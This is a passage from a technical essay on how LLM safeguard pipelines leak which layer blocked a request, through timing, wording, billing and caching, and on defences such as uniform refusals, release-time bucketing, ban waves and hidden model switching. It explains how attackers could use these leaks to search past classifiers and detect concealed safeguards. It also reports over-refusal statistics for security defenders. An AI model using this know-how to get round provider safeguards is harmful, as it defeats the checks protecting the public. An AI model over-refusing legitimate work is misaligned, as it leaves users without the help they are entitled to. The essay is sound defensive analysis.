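For advantages of 0.2 and 0.3, the limit is 0.44. This limit applies only if the two signals vary independently once the layer is fixed. In the token example, both signals depend on the length of the answer, so the formula would give a limit of about 0.06 when the real advantage is 1. The auditor can use the formula as a check, but only a guesser that uses both signals can find a leak of this kind. Even with independent signals, the pair of layers that is easiest to separate with one observation may not be the easiest with several, so the auditor should compare every pair again.

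The timing data should cover the whole stream, not only the wait for the first token. Yan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Mirage* that if a service delays only the first token while the model keeps writing, the built-up tokens arrive in a burst. A guesser that sees only the first token's arrival time would miss the burst.

After fixing a leak, the auditor should train a new guesser on all the remaining signals, in case another one separates the same layers.

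### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes the system as it was when tested, and a new model can undo a fix even if the developer hasn't changed the software around it. Sun and Xiao's software hid cached prompts by making their response times match those of uncached ones. On the model they had designed it for, the remaining leak was within measurement noise. They then tried one version of the software on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses different parts of its network for different text. That model's processing time depended on the content, and cached prompts were detectable with an advantage of 0.68 to 0.80 until Sun and Xiao adapted the software.

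Changing a threshold moves requests from one layer to another. In one of Cognetti and Krishnamachari's configurations, Jev blocked every prompt with a harm score of at least 0.5. In another, it blocked only prompts scoring at least 0.9 and checked the model's answers to those scoring between 0.3 and 0.9. Input blocks fell from 722 in the first configuration to 662 in the second, while model refusals rose from 8 to 15 and output blocks from 0 to 13. The second configuration could also add a timing leak. Answers to prompts with middling scores have to wait for an extra check, so a slow answer would be a clue to the prompt's score even when no layer blocked anything.

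Server load can matter as much. Sun and Xiao used two servers to test a simpler defence that hid cached prompts on each server separately. They detected no leak under steady load. They then repeatedly took one server out of service and brought it back. A cached prompt went to the busy server that had stored it, while a new prompt could go to the idle one. The single-probe advantage was 0.061 shortly before the second server returned and 0.393 as it returned.

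A developer should repeat the audit after any change to the model, a classifier, a threshold, the response format or the way the service assigns requests to servers. Each audit should cover quiet periods, busy periods and moments when servers join or leave. The audit report should give the worst result along with the average, because an attacker can choose when to send requests.

The auditor can reuse the test requests but should train a new guesser each time. An old guesser may fail after an update just because the signals have changed, which would make the leak seem fixed when it isn't.

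### Common errors

Several mistakes can make an audit misleading even if its calculations are correct.

- Some auditors test only the message text. In the example with uniform text and a timing difference, they would report no leak, although an outsider could still name the layer two times in three.
- Testing from inside the provider's network removes much of the delay that customers experience, so a timing leak may look larger than it is. It can also hide leaks, because the requests may bypass the public gateway, which adds its own headers and error codes. The auditor should test through the public address, both from an ordinary connection and from a rented server near the provider's data centre, since an attacker can rent one too.
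- Averages over ordinary traffic can conceal what happens at layers that rarely fire. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test of the configuration with answer checks, someone who always guessed "input classifier" would have been right for 96% of blocks without looking at a single response. Even if every response had named the layer, the mutual information would have been only 0.29 bits per block. An attacker would care most about the other 4%, which had passed the input classifier. The auditor should report results for each layer separately and state how many blocks each result is based on.
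- If near-copies of one request appear in both halves of the data, the guesser can recognise the request from its usual length or delay. All versions of a request should go into the same half.

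## Making all blocked requests look alike

When an audit shows that outsiders can tell the layers apart, the obvious remedy is a uniform refusal, which looks the same whichever layer blocked the request. McKenzie and colleagues recommend giving every rejection a consistent format and response time. The developer has to deal with the wording, the codes and charges, the timing, and any text the user has already seen. It makes sense to start with the wording, because some ways of producing it take time, which changes the delays the developer then has to hide.

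Even a perfect uniform refusal shows that the request failed, so an attacker can still run a joint search.

### One message for every block

Giving both classifiers the same standard message is easy, but as the search examples showed, it gives little protection if the model's own refusals still look different.

Copying a typical model refusal and sending it after every classifier block can still reveal which layer fired, because the model varies its wording. Suppose the model writes "I can't help with that" in 30% of its refusals, and every classifier block returns that same sentence. A user who sees it once can't be sure which layer sent it, but any other wording must have come from the model. Someone who guesses "classifier" for that sentence and "model" for everything else will be right about every classifier block and 70% of model refusals, which is a single-probe advantage of 0.7. Repeating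 the request makes the guess more reliable, because the model would write that sentence five times in a row only 0.2% of the time.

The two kinds of refusal therefore need to match in how often each wording occurs. Write $P_c(r)$ for the chance of response $r$ after a classifier block and $P_m(r)$ for its chance after a model refusal. The single-probe advantage from the text is

$$\varepsilon = \tfrac12\sum_r \left|P_c(r)-P_m(r)\right|,$$

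which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. They also have to match for each request, so drawing at random from a file of old refusals isn't enough. A model that declines the snake venom question will probably mention venom, and a stored refusal about malware won't.

One solution is to replace the model's refusals with the standard message. This requires software that recognises refusals, and any it misses reach the user in the model's own words. If it misses 10% of refusals at random, an attacker who sends the same request five times has a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the model's own refusals. A developer who trains the model can make refusals easier to recognise by teaching it to begin each one with an internal marker, which the service removes before sending anything. Replacing cautious partial answers with the standard message would take useful help away from honest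 users, but leaving them unchanged shows that the request got past the input classifier.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest the opposite solution, which is to instruct the main model to write a refusal whenever a classifier blocks a request. The student would get a reply that mentions the question, and the wording would vary naturally. But a refusal written on instruction may be shorter or more formal than a spontaneous one. The developer can avoid this difference by also discarding the model's spontaneous refusals and having it write replacements from the same instruction. Writing a 30-token replacement at 50 tokens a second adds 0.6 seconds. The service still has to recognise the spontaneous refusals to replace them.

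This method also sends the flagged request to the model, which may answer it despite the instruction to refuse. The output classifier should therefore check the model's response, and the service needs a fixed message to send if the classifier flags it. If that message appears only after classifier blocks, it is also a clue to which safeguard fired, so the developer should count how often it appears after each kind of block.

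### Codes, charges and conversation history

Every blocked request needs to return the same status code, stop reason and set of fields. If a field is present but empty after one kind of block and absent after another, users can tell the two apart. The service can keep a category field if it also fills in that field for model refusals, which requires a classifier to categorize them.

Charges for blocked requests also need to look alike. Sun and Xiao used timing changes to hide cache hits on prompts, but a discount for cached text would still have revealed them. Their design therefore reports and bills a hidden cache hit as if the text had not been cached, and they point out that any rate limit that discounts cached text has to do the same. For a pipeline, a simple policy is to charge for the input tokens of every blocked request and nothing for the output. Users can already count their input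 tokens, so the bill tells them nothing new. Honest users would then pay for blocks that some providers now make free.

Conversation history is harder to fix, because a blocked question that stays in it can trigger the input classifier again on the next turn. A chat service can drop every refused turn before it processes the next message. API customers usually send the history themselves, so the service would have to recognise refused turns in that history and remove them.

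### Running every stage after an early block

With early rejection, an input block can arrive before the model would have written anything. McKenzie and colleagues suggest sending every request through all the stages, even if an earlier one flags it. This also lets the developer log the later stages' verdicts, which are missing under early rejection.

The extra computing is modest in normal use. If the input classifier blocks 1% of requests and those requests would have produced answers of average length, the main model does about 1% more work. But an attacker who sends thousands of blocked requests uses far more of the provider's computing than before, because each request runs the main model as well as a small classifier.

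By itself, this fix can reveal whether the model would have answered a blocked request, which early rejection kept hidden. Take the earlier service, with each classifier needing 0.2 seconds and the model writing 50 tokens a second. If every stage runs, a flagged request takes 1 second when the model refuses in 30 tokens and 6.4 seconds when it answers in 300. The user gets the same standard message in both cases, but after different delays. Early rejection would have returned both blocks after 0.2 seconds. An attacker who can see the difference could work on getting past the model's refusals without first getting past the input classifier.

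Running every stage therefore equalises the steps but not the time they take. The designers of web encryption made the same mistake.

### How timing defeated a uniform error message

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most web traffic. In an older mode called CBC, the sender attaches an authentication code to the message, adds padding to reach a fixed block size, and encrypts the result. The receiver decrypts the message, then checks the padding, then the authentication code. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) explains that an earlier attack, by Serge Vaudenay, works if the attacker can detect when the padding check has succeeded, even though the authentication check then fails. The attacker alters encrypted messages and learns about their contents from which check fails.

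The first remedy was to return the same error for bad padding and failed authentication. Response time could still reveal which check had failed if the receiver stopped after finding bad padding, so the TLS 1.1 and 1.2 standards recommended running the authentication check anyway, as Packt's *Lucky 13* describes. Running every stage of a safeguard pipeline, even after one stage blocks the request, is the same remedy.

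In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson showed that this defense wasn't enough. For certain message lengths, correct padding left slightly less data for the authentication check to process, so the check finished a few hundred clock cycles sooner, or roughly a tenth of a microsecond. An attacker on the same local network could recover a block of encrypted text by timing the error messages from about 8 million TLS sessions. About 520,000 sessions were enough if the text used a restricted alphabet common for web data.

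This happened even though Paterson and two other colleagues had proved in 2011 that this part of TLS was secure. Their proof assumed that an attacker could not tell why decryption had failed, but software that followed the standards' advice did not meet that assumption. An assessor who assumes inseparable access when testing a pipeline also risks relying on an assumption that the pipeline does not meet.

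AlFardan and Paterson considered adding random delays but rejected this because an attacker can average them out. Instead, they helped software makers remove the timing difference and recommended abandoning CBC mode in the long term. A language model service would probably notice 8 million failed attempts long before they finished. But the response times of its safeguard layers can differ by hundreds of milliseconds, which an attacker can detect with a handful of requests.

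### Holding blocks to fixed release times

A service can also send refusals only at set times after a request arrives, regardless of when it finishes its work. If a refusal is ready between two of these times, the service holds it until the later one. *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior* calls this *bucketing*.

If there are $k$ release times, the delay $T$ can take only $k$ values. Its uncertainty is largest when all of them are equally likely, so the information it carries about the layer $L$ satisfies

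$$I(L;T) \le H(T) \le \log_2 k.$$

A single release time reveals nothing, two release times reveal at most 1 bit per response, and four reveal at most 2 bits. Suppose the service above uses early rejection, so input blocks take 0.2 seconds, model refusals take 0.8 seconds and output blocks take 6.4 seconds. Suppose also that each layer accounts for a third of blocks.

| Release times for blocks | Average wait | Information about the layer |
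|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 s | 1.58 bits |
| 1 s and 7 s | 3 s | 0.92 bits |
| 7 s only | 7 s | 0 bits |

The middle option adds an average of half a second of delay and makes input blocks look like model refusals. In the example with three layers that each let through 1% of attempts, this raises the number of attempts the attacker needs from 300 to 10,100. The single release time forces the attacker to search for a way past all three layers at once, but everyone the service blocks has to wait seven seconds.

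Some results won't be ready by the last release time. A 500-token answer takes more than ten seconds to write and check, so a block on it would arrive late and reveal that the output classifier fired. Dantas and colleagues also had to choose between sending late results immediately, which adds new observable times, and dropping them, which users may not accept; they chose to send them immediately. A provider could instead limit answer length, or check each answer while the model is still writing it.

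#### What repeated responses add up to

The limit of $\log_2 k$ bits applies to one response. After $n$ responses, the general limit is $n\log_2 k$, but cryptographers have proved much lower totals for some systems. Köpf and Dürmuth, who proposed bucketing in 2009, showed that $n$ measurements reveal at most

$$k\log_2(n+1)$$

bits about a secret key. The proof assumes that the same input always takes the same time and that the attacker does not know or choose the messages the key operates on. Software can arrange the second condition by *blinding*, which means scrambling each message with a fresh random number before using the key. The order of the response times then tells the attacker nothing, and only the tally matters. Each of the $k$ times can occur anywhere from 0 to $n$ times, which allows at most $(n+1)^k$ tallies.

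Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, tightened the limit. Dantas and colleagues use the formula

$$\log_2\binom{n+k-1}{n},$$

which counts the possible tallies exactly. In their example, a program with a 512-bit key and 512 possible running times could reveal the whole key in 153 measurements. With three release times, 153 measurements reveal at most 14 bits.

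This result doesn't carry over to a safeguard pipeline. The user chooses every request, so there is nothing like blinding. The secret is which layer blocked each new request, rather than one fixed key, and the response can reveal it immediately. The general limit therefore applies to 153 responses with three release times, which is about 242 bits instead of 14. A developer who leaves two distinguishable release times should assume that the attacker can use the difference on every request.

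Real computers also release results slightly late. When Dantas and colleagues tested bucketing on Java programs, results came out within an interval after each release time instead of exactly on it. The method cut the capacity of the timing channel by 84% in one version and 78% in another, less than the theoretical reduction for perfectly regular timing. In a pipeline, lateness is harmless if it is the same for every layer. It leaks information if, for example, refusals released just after the server has been busy with a long answer tend to arrive a few milliseconds later than others.

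### Imitating a slow response without doing the work

An input block can be held until the release time without running the model. Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, uses this idea to hide whether a prompt was cached. Earlier defences stopped one customer's request from reusing another's cached text, so the computer repeated work it had already done. Mirage reuses the cached text but has the gateway delay the answer. Mirage draws a target time from recent responses to uncached prompts and delays every token by the same amount, so the spacing between tokens still looks normal. The processor handles other requests during the delay.

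The delay reduced the success rate of three published timing attacks to nearly that of guessing. Mirage also handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as the defences that isolate customers from one another. It delays only sensitive text that someone appears to be probing, so most users still get the cache's speed.

Choosing how long to delay a response is harder for blocked requests than for cached prompts. The time a prompt takes without the cache depends mostly on its length and the server's load, both of which the gateway can estimate. The time a blocked answer would have taken depends on how much the model would have written, which the service can't know without running the model.

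The service could give each input block the delay of a randomly chosen past output block. Over many requests, the two kinds of block would then have the same distribution of delays, but an attacker could still tell them apart by repeating one request. If the attacker sends it ten times, a real output block might take around six seconds every time, while the imitated delay varies between one second and twelve. As with wording, the distributions have to match for each request. The service could give repeated copies of a request the same delay, but a small change of wording would then alter the imitated delay far more than a real one. A single release time avoids the problem because every request has the same target.

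Sun and Xiao tested two versions of their software. One predicts when an uncached response would have been ready. The other reproduces the delay by reserving processor time for the work the cache saved, and fills that time with other requests where it can. On one test workload, the prediction version kept 98% of an unprotected system's throughput, and the reservation version kept less. Sun and Xiao recommend reservation where processing times are hard to predict. The length of a model's answer is also hard to predict, which is an argument for either running every stage or using one release time.

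Even with delays, the cache can reveal whether the model read a blocked prompt. If an input block stops the prompt first, the prompt's opening isn't cached, so a later request with the same opening may run slower or cost more than it would after a model refusal. Running every stage removes this difference. A provider that prefers delays can instead keep blocked prompts out of the cache, whichever layer blocked them.

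### Checking an answer before the user sees it

The standard message can't undo a sentence the user has already seen, so the service has to decide how much of an answer to check before showing any of it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. The service can hold the whole answer and check it once, pause the model after each sentence for a check, or check each sentence while the model writes the next, showing it only after it passes.

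The delay estimates come from replaying recorded answers that no check stopped. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 short sentences, and each check took 36 milliseconds. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the model takes 0.2 seconds to write a sentence and 3.2 seconds to write the whole answer.

| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole answer | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
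| Model pauses for each check | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Checks run while the model writes | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

Pausing sixteen times for a 36-millisecond check adds 576 milliseconds. Parallel checking adds only the last 36 milliseconds, provided each check finishes before the model has written the next sentence. On a very fast model, the checks fall behind, and Yu and colleagues report an added delay of 102.5 milliseconds at 320 tokens a second.

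Parallel checking doesn't hide the output classifier. If the fifth sentence fails its check, the user has already seen four, and the break shows that the model was answering. McKenzie and colleagues add that an attacker might piece together much of the content from the visible beginnings of several blocked answers. To make every output block look like an input block, the system has to hold the whole answer until it passes the check, so every user has to wait.

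A service can compromise by holding back the first few sentences. SentGuard flags most harmful answers early. The figures below are its average results over five sets of test conversations, again assuming sentences of ten tokens.

| Sentences held before showing any text | First text appears | Harmful answers flagged by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 s | 80% |
| 2 | 0.44 s | 91% |
| 4 | 0.84 s | 95% |
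| 6 | 1.24 s | 97% |

If the service holds back six sentences, nearly all output blocks in these tests would come before the user had seen anything. This delay also solves much of the problem with slow release times. If an input check takes 0.2 seconds, allowed answers start to appear after 1.44 seconds, and the service can send every refusal at 1.5 seconds instead of seven. The service must also recognise the model's own refusals within those 1.5 seconds.

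About 3% of the harmful answers would either be cut off in view of the user or escape the classifier. That share could be much larger against an attacker, because the tests did not include people trying to delay detection. The developer should measure the share with adaptive attacks before relying on a short window.

Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers in at least one check. The test data included harmless conversations designed to look suspicious, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower. But an honest user whose answer was wrongly blocked would see the same uninformative message as an attacker.

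### What honest users lose

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how often language models refuse people who defend computer systems, using 2,390 requests from a national student competition in which teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. They refused 43.8% of requests to tighten a system's security settings, 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, and no requests to analyse logs.

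The three models date from 2024, and their refusal rates ranged from 6.6% to 19.5%, so the average is a poor guide to how often a defender would be refused today. It is also unclear what the 12.2% includes. The paper counts evasive or overly general answers as refusals, but Campbell (2026), summarizing the same study in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the figure as outright refusals and says that unhelpful answers would raise it further.

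The study did not test whether a more informative refusal would have helped, but one finding suggests that it might. Students who said they had permission, for instance by mentioning the competition, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may have come from the tasks in their requests, but when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of permission from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The published rates imply that only about 120 to 150 requests contained such a statement, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

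A person who gets a bare refusal will naturally try to explain why the request is legitimate, which would often have made things worse with these models. A message identifying the problem could have saved the student several attempts during a live attack, but it would have helped an attacker in the same way.

Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to affect automated defenders more, arguing that a software agent can't rephrase a refused request and may fail without telling anyone. However, an agent can retry in different words, as the automated attacks described earlier do, but its developer has to plan for refusals and make sure the agent reports them.

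Identical refusals make it harder for developers who build on the service to find faults. Suppose the biology quiz app sends the model a question along with ten reference articles, and the service returns the standard refusal. The question or one of the articles might have caused the block, or the model itself might have refused. If a single article triggers the input classifier, the developer can find it in about four requests by removing half of the remaining articles each time. But these requests are small variations on a blocked one, so the provider may mistake debugging for an attack.

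The developer also can't tell whether another model would help. Retrying with one makes sense if an overcautious classifier blocked the question, but perhaps not if the account has lost access. Account restrictions should therefore keep a separate message. An attacker learns little from it, since a restriction applies to every request from the account.

### Whether the law requires a reason

A provider in Europe may ask whether such a vague refusal is lawful. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they impose restrictions such as removing content, suspending all or part of the service, or closing an account because a user's content is illegal or breaks their terms.

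The article covers services that store information for their users at the users' request. A chatbot that writes a new answer to each question doesn't fit that description neatly, although features such as published conversations come closer. Even if a chatbot counts as a hosting service, a single refusal is not clearly one of the listed restrictions, though an account ban fits the list much better. A refusal removes nothing the user posted, and the user can still ask other questions. Someone could argue that a refusal suspends part of the service, but the text is unclear on this point.

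If the duty does apply, it still allows a uniform refusal. The statement has to cover the facts behind the decision, the rule the provider relied on, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. The article doesn't mention naming the classifier. A provider could therefore tell every blocked user which rule the request appeared to break without revealing which layer blocked it. Knowing the rule may still help an attacker decide what to change, as in the experiments where a guardrail's explanations made attacks succeed more often.

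### Appeals and fuller reasons for verified customers

An appeal process can restore some of what honest users lose when all refusals look alike. Each refusal includes a reference number, which the user can send to the provider with an explanation. A reviewer then checks the internal logs to see which layer blocked the request and decides whether the block was a mistake. The number must not reveal the layer, so every part of the pipeline has to draw its numbers from the same random source.

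Suppose a service blocks 10,000 requests a day and users appeal 1% of them. At five minutes each, the 100 appeals take one reviewer a little over eight hours. That workload is manageable, but appeals are too slow to help a defender whose system is under attack. Attackers can appeal too, so the provider should tell users only whether it will allow the request, and should limit how many appeals each account can make.

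Verified customers can get more help without waiting. Campbell argues that a system should treat authorization as a separate signal instead of a sentence in the prompt. For the student competition, the organisers could have given the provider a list of team accounts in advance. The provider could then have adjusted the safeguards for those accounts and shown the teams which layer had blocked a request. Students would not have needed to persuade the model, and an attacker couldn't have gained the same treatment by claiming to be on a team.

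A provider that gives verified customers the detailed reason for a block also has to trust everyone else who can see it. If the reason is part of the API response, a customer's app may show it to thousands of unverified people. Sun and Xiao point out that resellers pool many users behind one account and that thieves can steal account credentials. It is safer to keep the public response uniform and put the details in a separate console that requires its own login.

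Releasing the details a day later is weak protection on its own, because an attacker can send hundreds of variations at once and read all the results the next morning. With three layers that each let through 1% of attempts, a few hundred variations a day would usually be enough to find a way past one layer per day. Daily totals can also reveal individual results, since a customer who sends only one request can read its result from the total. Delayed reports should therefore go only to verified customers too, unless the provider withholds the breakdown for accounts with too few blocks to hide an individual result.

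## Concealing that a safeguard has fired

Unlike a uniform refusal, a hidden trigger leaves the user with some kind of answer and no sign at the time that a safeguard has fired. This can disrupt even a joint search for an attempt that passes every layer, because the attacker has to recognise that attempt when it succeeds.

Developers can hide a trigger in four main ways.

| Design | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can no longer infer |
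|---|---|---|
| Silent flag with later action | a full, normal answer | which request raised a flag, or whether any did |
| Weaker model without notice | a complete but less capable answer | whether a poor answer comes from a safeguard or from the model's ordinary limits |
| Answer without the dangerous detail | a plausible answer with a gap in it | whether the answer is complete |
| Checks on a random sample of requests | some blocks and some full answers | whether a request that got through once would get through again |

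If a safeguard only flags a request silently, the attacker still receives the harmful answer, and limiting the damage depends on later action. Switching to a weaker model or giving an incomplete answer is meant to withhold the dangerous part.

### How a delay hides the cause

Suppose an attacker sends 300 variations of a request in a week. If the service blocks each flagged request immediately, the attacker gets 300 separate results and knows which variations to keep. If the service answers all of them and closes the account a week later, the attacker gets only one result for all 300. Even if only one variation raised a flag, it could be any of the 300. If 30 did, there are more than $10^{41}$ possible sets of 30.

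The delay must vary from flag to flag. If the provider always closes an account exactly seven days after a flag, the attacker can count back from the closure to find the flagged request. Someone who spread 300 requests evenly over a week sent one about every 34 minutes, far enough apart for the closure time to identify a single request. A ban wave, in which the provider acts on all flagged accounts on the same day, removes this clue.

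An attacker can recover the lost information by using more accounts. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of variations. With immediate blocks, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average to find one that gets through, and a single account may be enough. With weekly waves, the attacker has to try one variation per account and so needs 100 accounts on average. Someone who can open five accounts a week would need 20 weeks. Trying several variations on each account doesn't help, because nearly every account would then have sent a flagged one.

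Sharing accounts works much better when flags are rare. If only one of 300 variations raises a flag, nine accounts could in principle be enough to identify it in a single wave, because they can end up in 512 combinations of open and closed. A delay therefore protects a classifier only if new accounts are expensive or the provider can link them to each other.

A safeguard can also show a notice without revealing which request triggered it. With some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI shows a message when a request needs extra safety checks. After many risky requests, the checks may temporarily run on every request from the account, including unrelated ones, so a user who sees the message on a harmless question can't tell which earlier request was responsible.

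### Ban waves and shadow bans

Game companies delay bans to hinder people who develop and sell cheating software. Riot Games makes the shooter VALORANT and its anti-cheat software, Vanguard. The company's *Vanguard x VALORANT* explains that Riot often detects a cheater immediately but waits before banning the account. If bans were instant, a cheat developer could keep changing the program and testing it on new accounts until it escaped detection. The delay slows this process and keeps each detection method useful for longer.

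Riot Games writes in *Vanguard x LoL* that it tries to block as many cheating methods as possible. When a block would make its detection method too easy to study, it instead detects the cheat silently and acts later, through bans that seem arbitrary. A language model provider could make the same choice separately for each safeguard layer.

Riot's published figures don't show how much delaying bans helps. With Vanguard, the number of games a cheater could play in League of Legends before being banned fell from more than 45 to fewer than 10, and Riot Games' *Vanguard x LoL Retrospective* describes the remaining delay as mostly deliberate. Riot can therefore remove cheaters much faster while still waiting a little, but the figures don't compare delayed bans with instant ones. Riot Games' *Vanguard hits new bans per second record* reports that cheating in ranked VALORANT games rose during a holiday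 period when staff could not release new detections. This is consistent with detections losing value as cheat developers adapt, but it doesn't test whether delaying bans helps.

Some ban waves have a reason other than concealment. The game company Blizzard attributes its waves of tens of thousands of bans to the extra work of analysing sophisticated cheats. So even if many companies ban cheaters in waves, that would not be evidence that concealment works.

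Riot acknowledges that some players have to put up with a cheater while it waits. Delays are also hard on innocent players. The player echa7s points out in *About the logic issues of anti-cheating* that someone banned by mistake will struggle to work out the cause if the ban arrives days later.

Social platforms have used a different kind of hidden restriction, the shadow ban. Users can still see their own posts, but the platform shows those posts to few other people or none. A spammer who gets no error message has less reason to open a new account, although looking for the posts from a second account can reveal the ban. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give most users reasons for restricting their content, including when they demote it, but makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial material such as spam.

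### Harm before the provider acts

The main drawback of a silent flag is that the attacker may get what they wanted before the provider acts. If an attacker gets 100 harmful answers a day from one account, and the provider closes the account seven days after the first answer raises a flag, the attacker will have 700 answers.

| Answers the harm requires | Share obtained before the account closes |
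|---|---|
| 1 | all |
| 500 | all |
| 5,000 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% |

Silent flags therefore suit harms that need many answers, such as a large fraud campaign or an attempt to copy a model by training another one on its output. If one good answer could help someone build a weapon, the provider should block the request immediately, even though the block gives the attacker information. Extra accounts also weaken silent flags, since an attacker with ten could collect 7,000 answers in the same week and complete the task that needs 5,000.

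Delayed action also depends on keeping records, because a provider that stores no requests has less to review later. OpenAI restricts accounts for suspicious cybersecurity activity, and it may also return errors on individual requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to retain. It doesn't explain why it treats these customers differently, nor does it present the account-level design as concealment.

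### Checking a random sample

Random checks also work better against harms that require many answers. If a service checks 5% of requests, someone who needs one harmful answer has at least a 95% chance of avoiding a check, while someone who needs 100 has a 0.6% chance of avoiding every check.

Random checks also make saved requests less reliable. If a classifier checks every request and always gives the same request the same verdict, one success shows that a request passes. Suppose instead that the service checks a random 20% of requests and blocks any that the classifier flags. A block still proves that the classifier flags the request, but a success may only mean that the request went unchecked. A request that the classifier would flag gets through 14 times in a row about 4% of the time, so an attacker needs about 14 successes to be reasonably sure that a saved request passes the classifier.

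But the attacker may not need to be sure, because this service lets through 80% of the requests its classifier would have blocked. Replacing a full check with a random one gives up far more protection than the attacker's confusion is worth. Random sampling makes more sense for an additional check that is too slow or expensive to run on everything, while the ordinary classifiers still check every request. If the additional check raises a silent flag instead of blocking, the attacker doesn't see its result.

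### How users notice a weaker answer

A provider that secretly switches to a weaker model has to hope the user won't notice the drop in quality. Suppose a user can see only whether the model succeeds at each task, and knows that the two models succeed at rates $a$ and $b$. To tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way, the user needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{a(1-a)}+\sqrt{b(1-b)}\right)}{a-b}\right)^2$$

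independent tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives realistic success rates. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without some of its safeguards, and Opus 4.8 is the weaker model that handled blocked Fable 5 requests at launch. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 succeeded 88% of the time and Opus 4.8 82.7%, so telling them apart would take about 480 tasks. On the harder "Diamond" tasks of FrontierCode, another coding test, Fable 5 succeeded 30.2% of the time and Opus 4.8 14.5%, so about 72 tasks would be enough.

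Switching to a weaker model is hardest to notice on tasks where that model is nearly as good, but on those tasks the switch also withholds the least. If the switch removes a dangerous ability that the attacker can easily test, the attacker will soon notice.

Users often have easier ways to tell that a safeguard has fired. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described sending suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.2. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2? (2026)*, a forum post, a paying user described responses that had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found GPT-5.2's name in a response. To conceal a switch, a provider would have to hide the replacement model's name and match the original model's speed, price and style.

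Altering the model itself doesn't reveal a second model's name, but it can create other clues. Anthropic tried this for Fable 5, and early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures that an attentive user might have noticed.

An answer that leaves out a dangerous detail fools an attacker only until they check it. Faulty code may fail within seconds, whereas a laboratory procedure with a missing step could waste weeks and expensive materials. An attacker who knows that some answers have gaps also has to check the complete ones. Leaving out details therefore protects best where checking is slow and expensive, but that is also where giving an honest user an incomplete answer by mistake does the most harm.

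### What AI developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch ChatGPT to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. The aim was to respond with more care, not to stop misuse. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decided whether to switch for each message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". A user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* objected to "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

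OpenAI also began switching users from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 before every product could show a notice. At the time of *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of the command-line program showed one, and OpenAI expected to add notices to the other products within days. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* passed on what appears to be OpenAI's wording about these plans. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets users choose to retry a delayed request on a faster model and promises that this control will not switch models silently.

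Anthropic went further towards concealment, then reversed its decision within days. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's system card described a safeguard against requests to help develop advanced language models, such as work on large-scale training systems. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original text. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective, without notifying the user, by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

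After an outcry from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" by choosing a hidden safeguard, which let it target requests more narrowly, with few false positives, and so release the model sooner.

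### Narrower targeting and the cost of mistakes

Anthropic's technical argument is plausible. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful request a score of 0.9. An attacker who can see blocks rewords the request until it scores 0.6, but one who can't see them gets it down only to 0.8. A visible safeguard therefore needs a threshold of 0.6 to stop the attacker, while a hidden one can use 0.8. The visible safeguard then also catches every honest request that scores between 0.6 and 0.8. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that when Anthropic made its safeguard visible, it warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

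But a safeguard that makes fewer mistakes can still do honest users more harm if those mistakes are hidden, because a hidden mistake can waste much more of a user's time. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly blocks 100 people a day, and each loses five minutes finding another way to do the task. A hidden safeguard wrongly affects only ten people a day, but each spends two hours working with a faulty answer. Honest users then lose 500 minutes a day to the visible safeguard and 1,200 to the hidden one.

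Developers can also reduce false positives without hiding anything. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes refining the classifiers and using signals about how trustworthy an account is. But that takes time, and Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly.

### Whether the design survives disclosure

Security engineers generally distrust protection that depends on keeping a design secret. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret.

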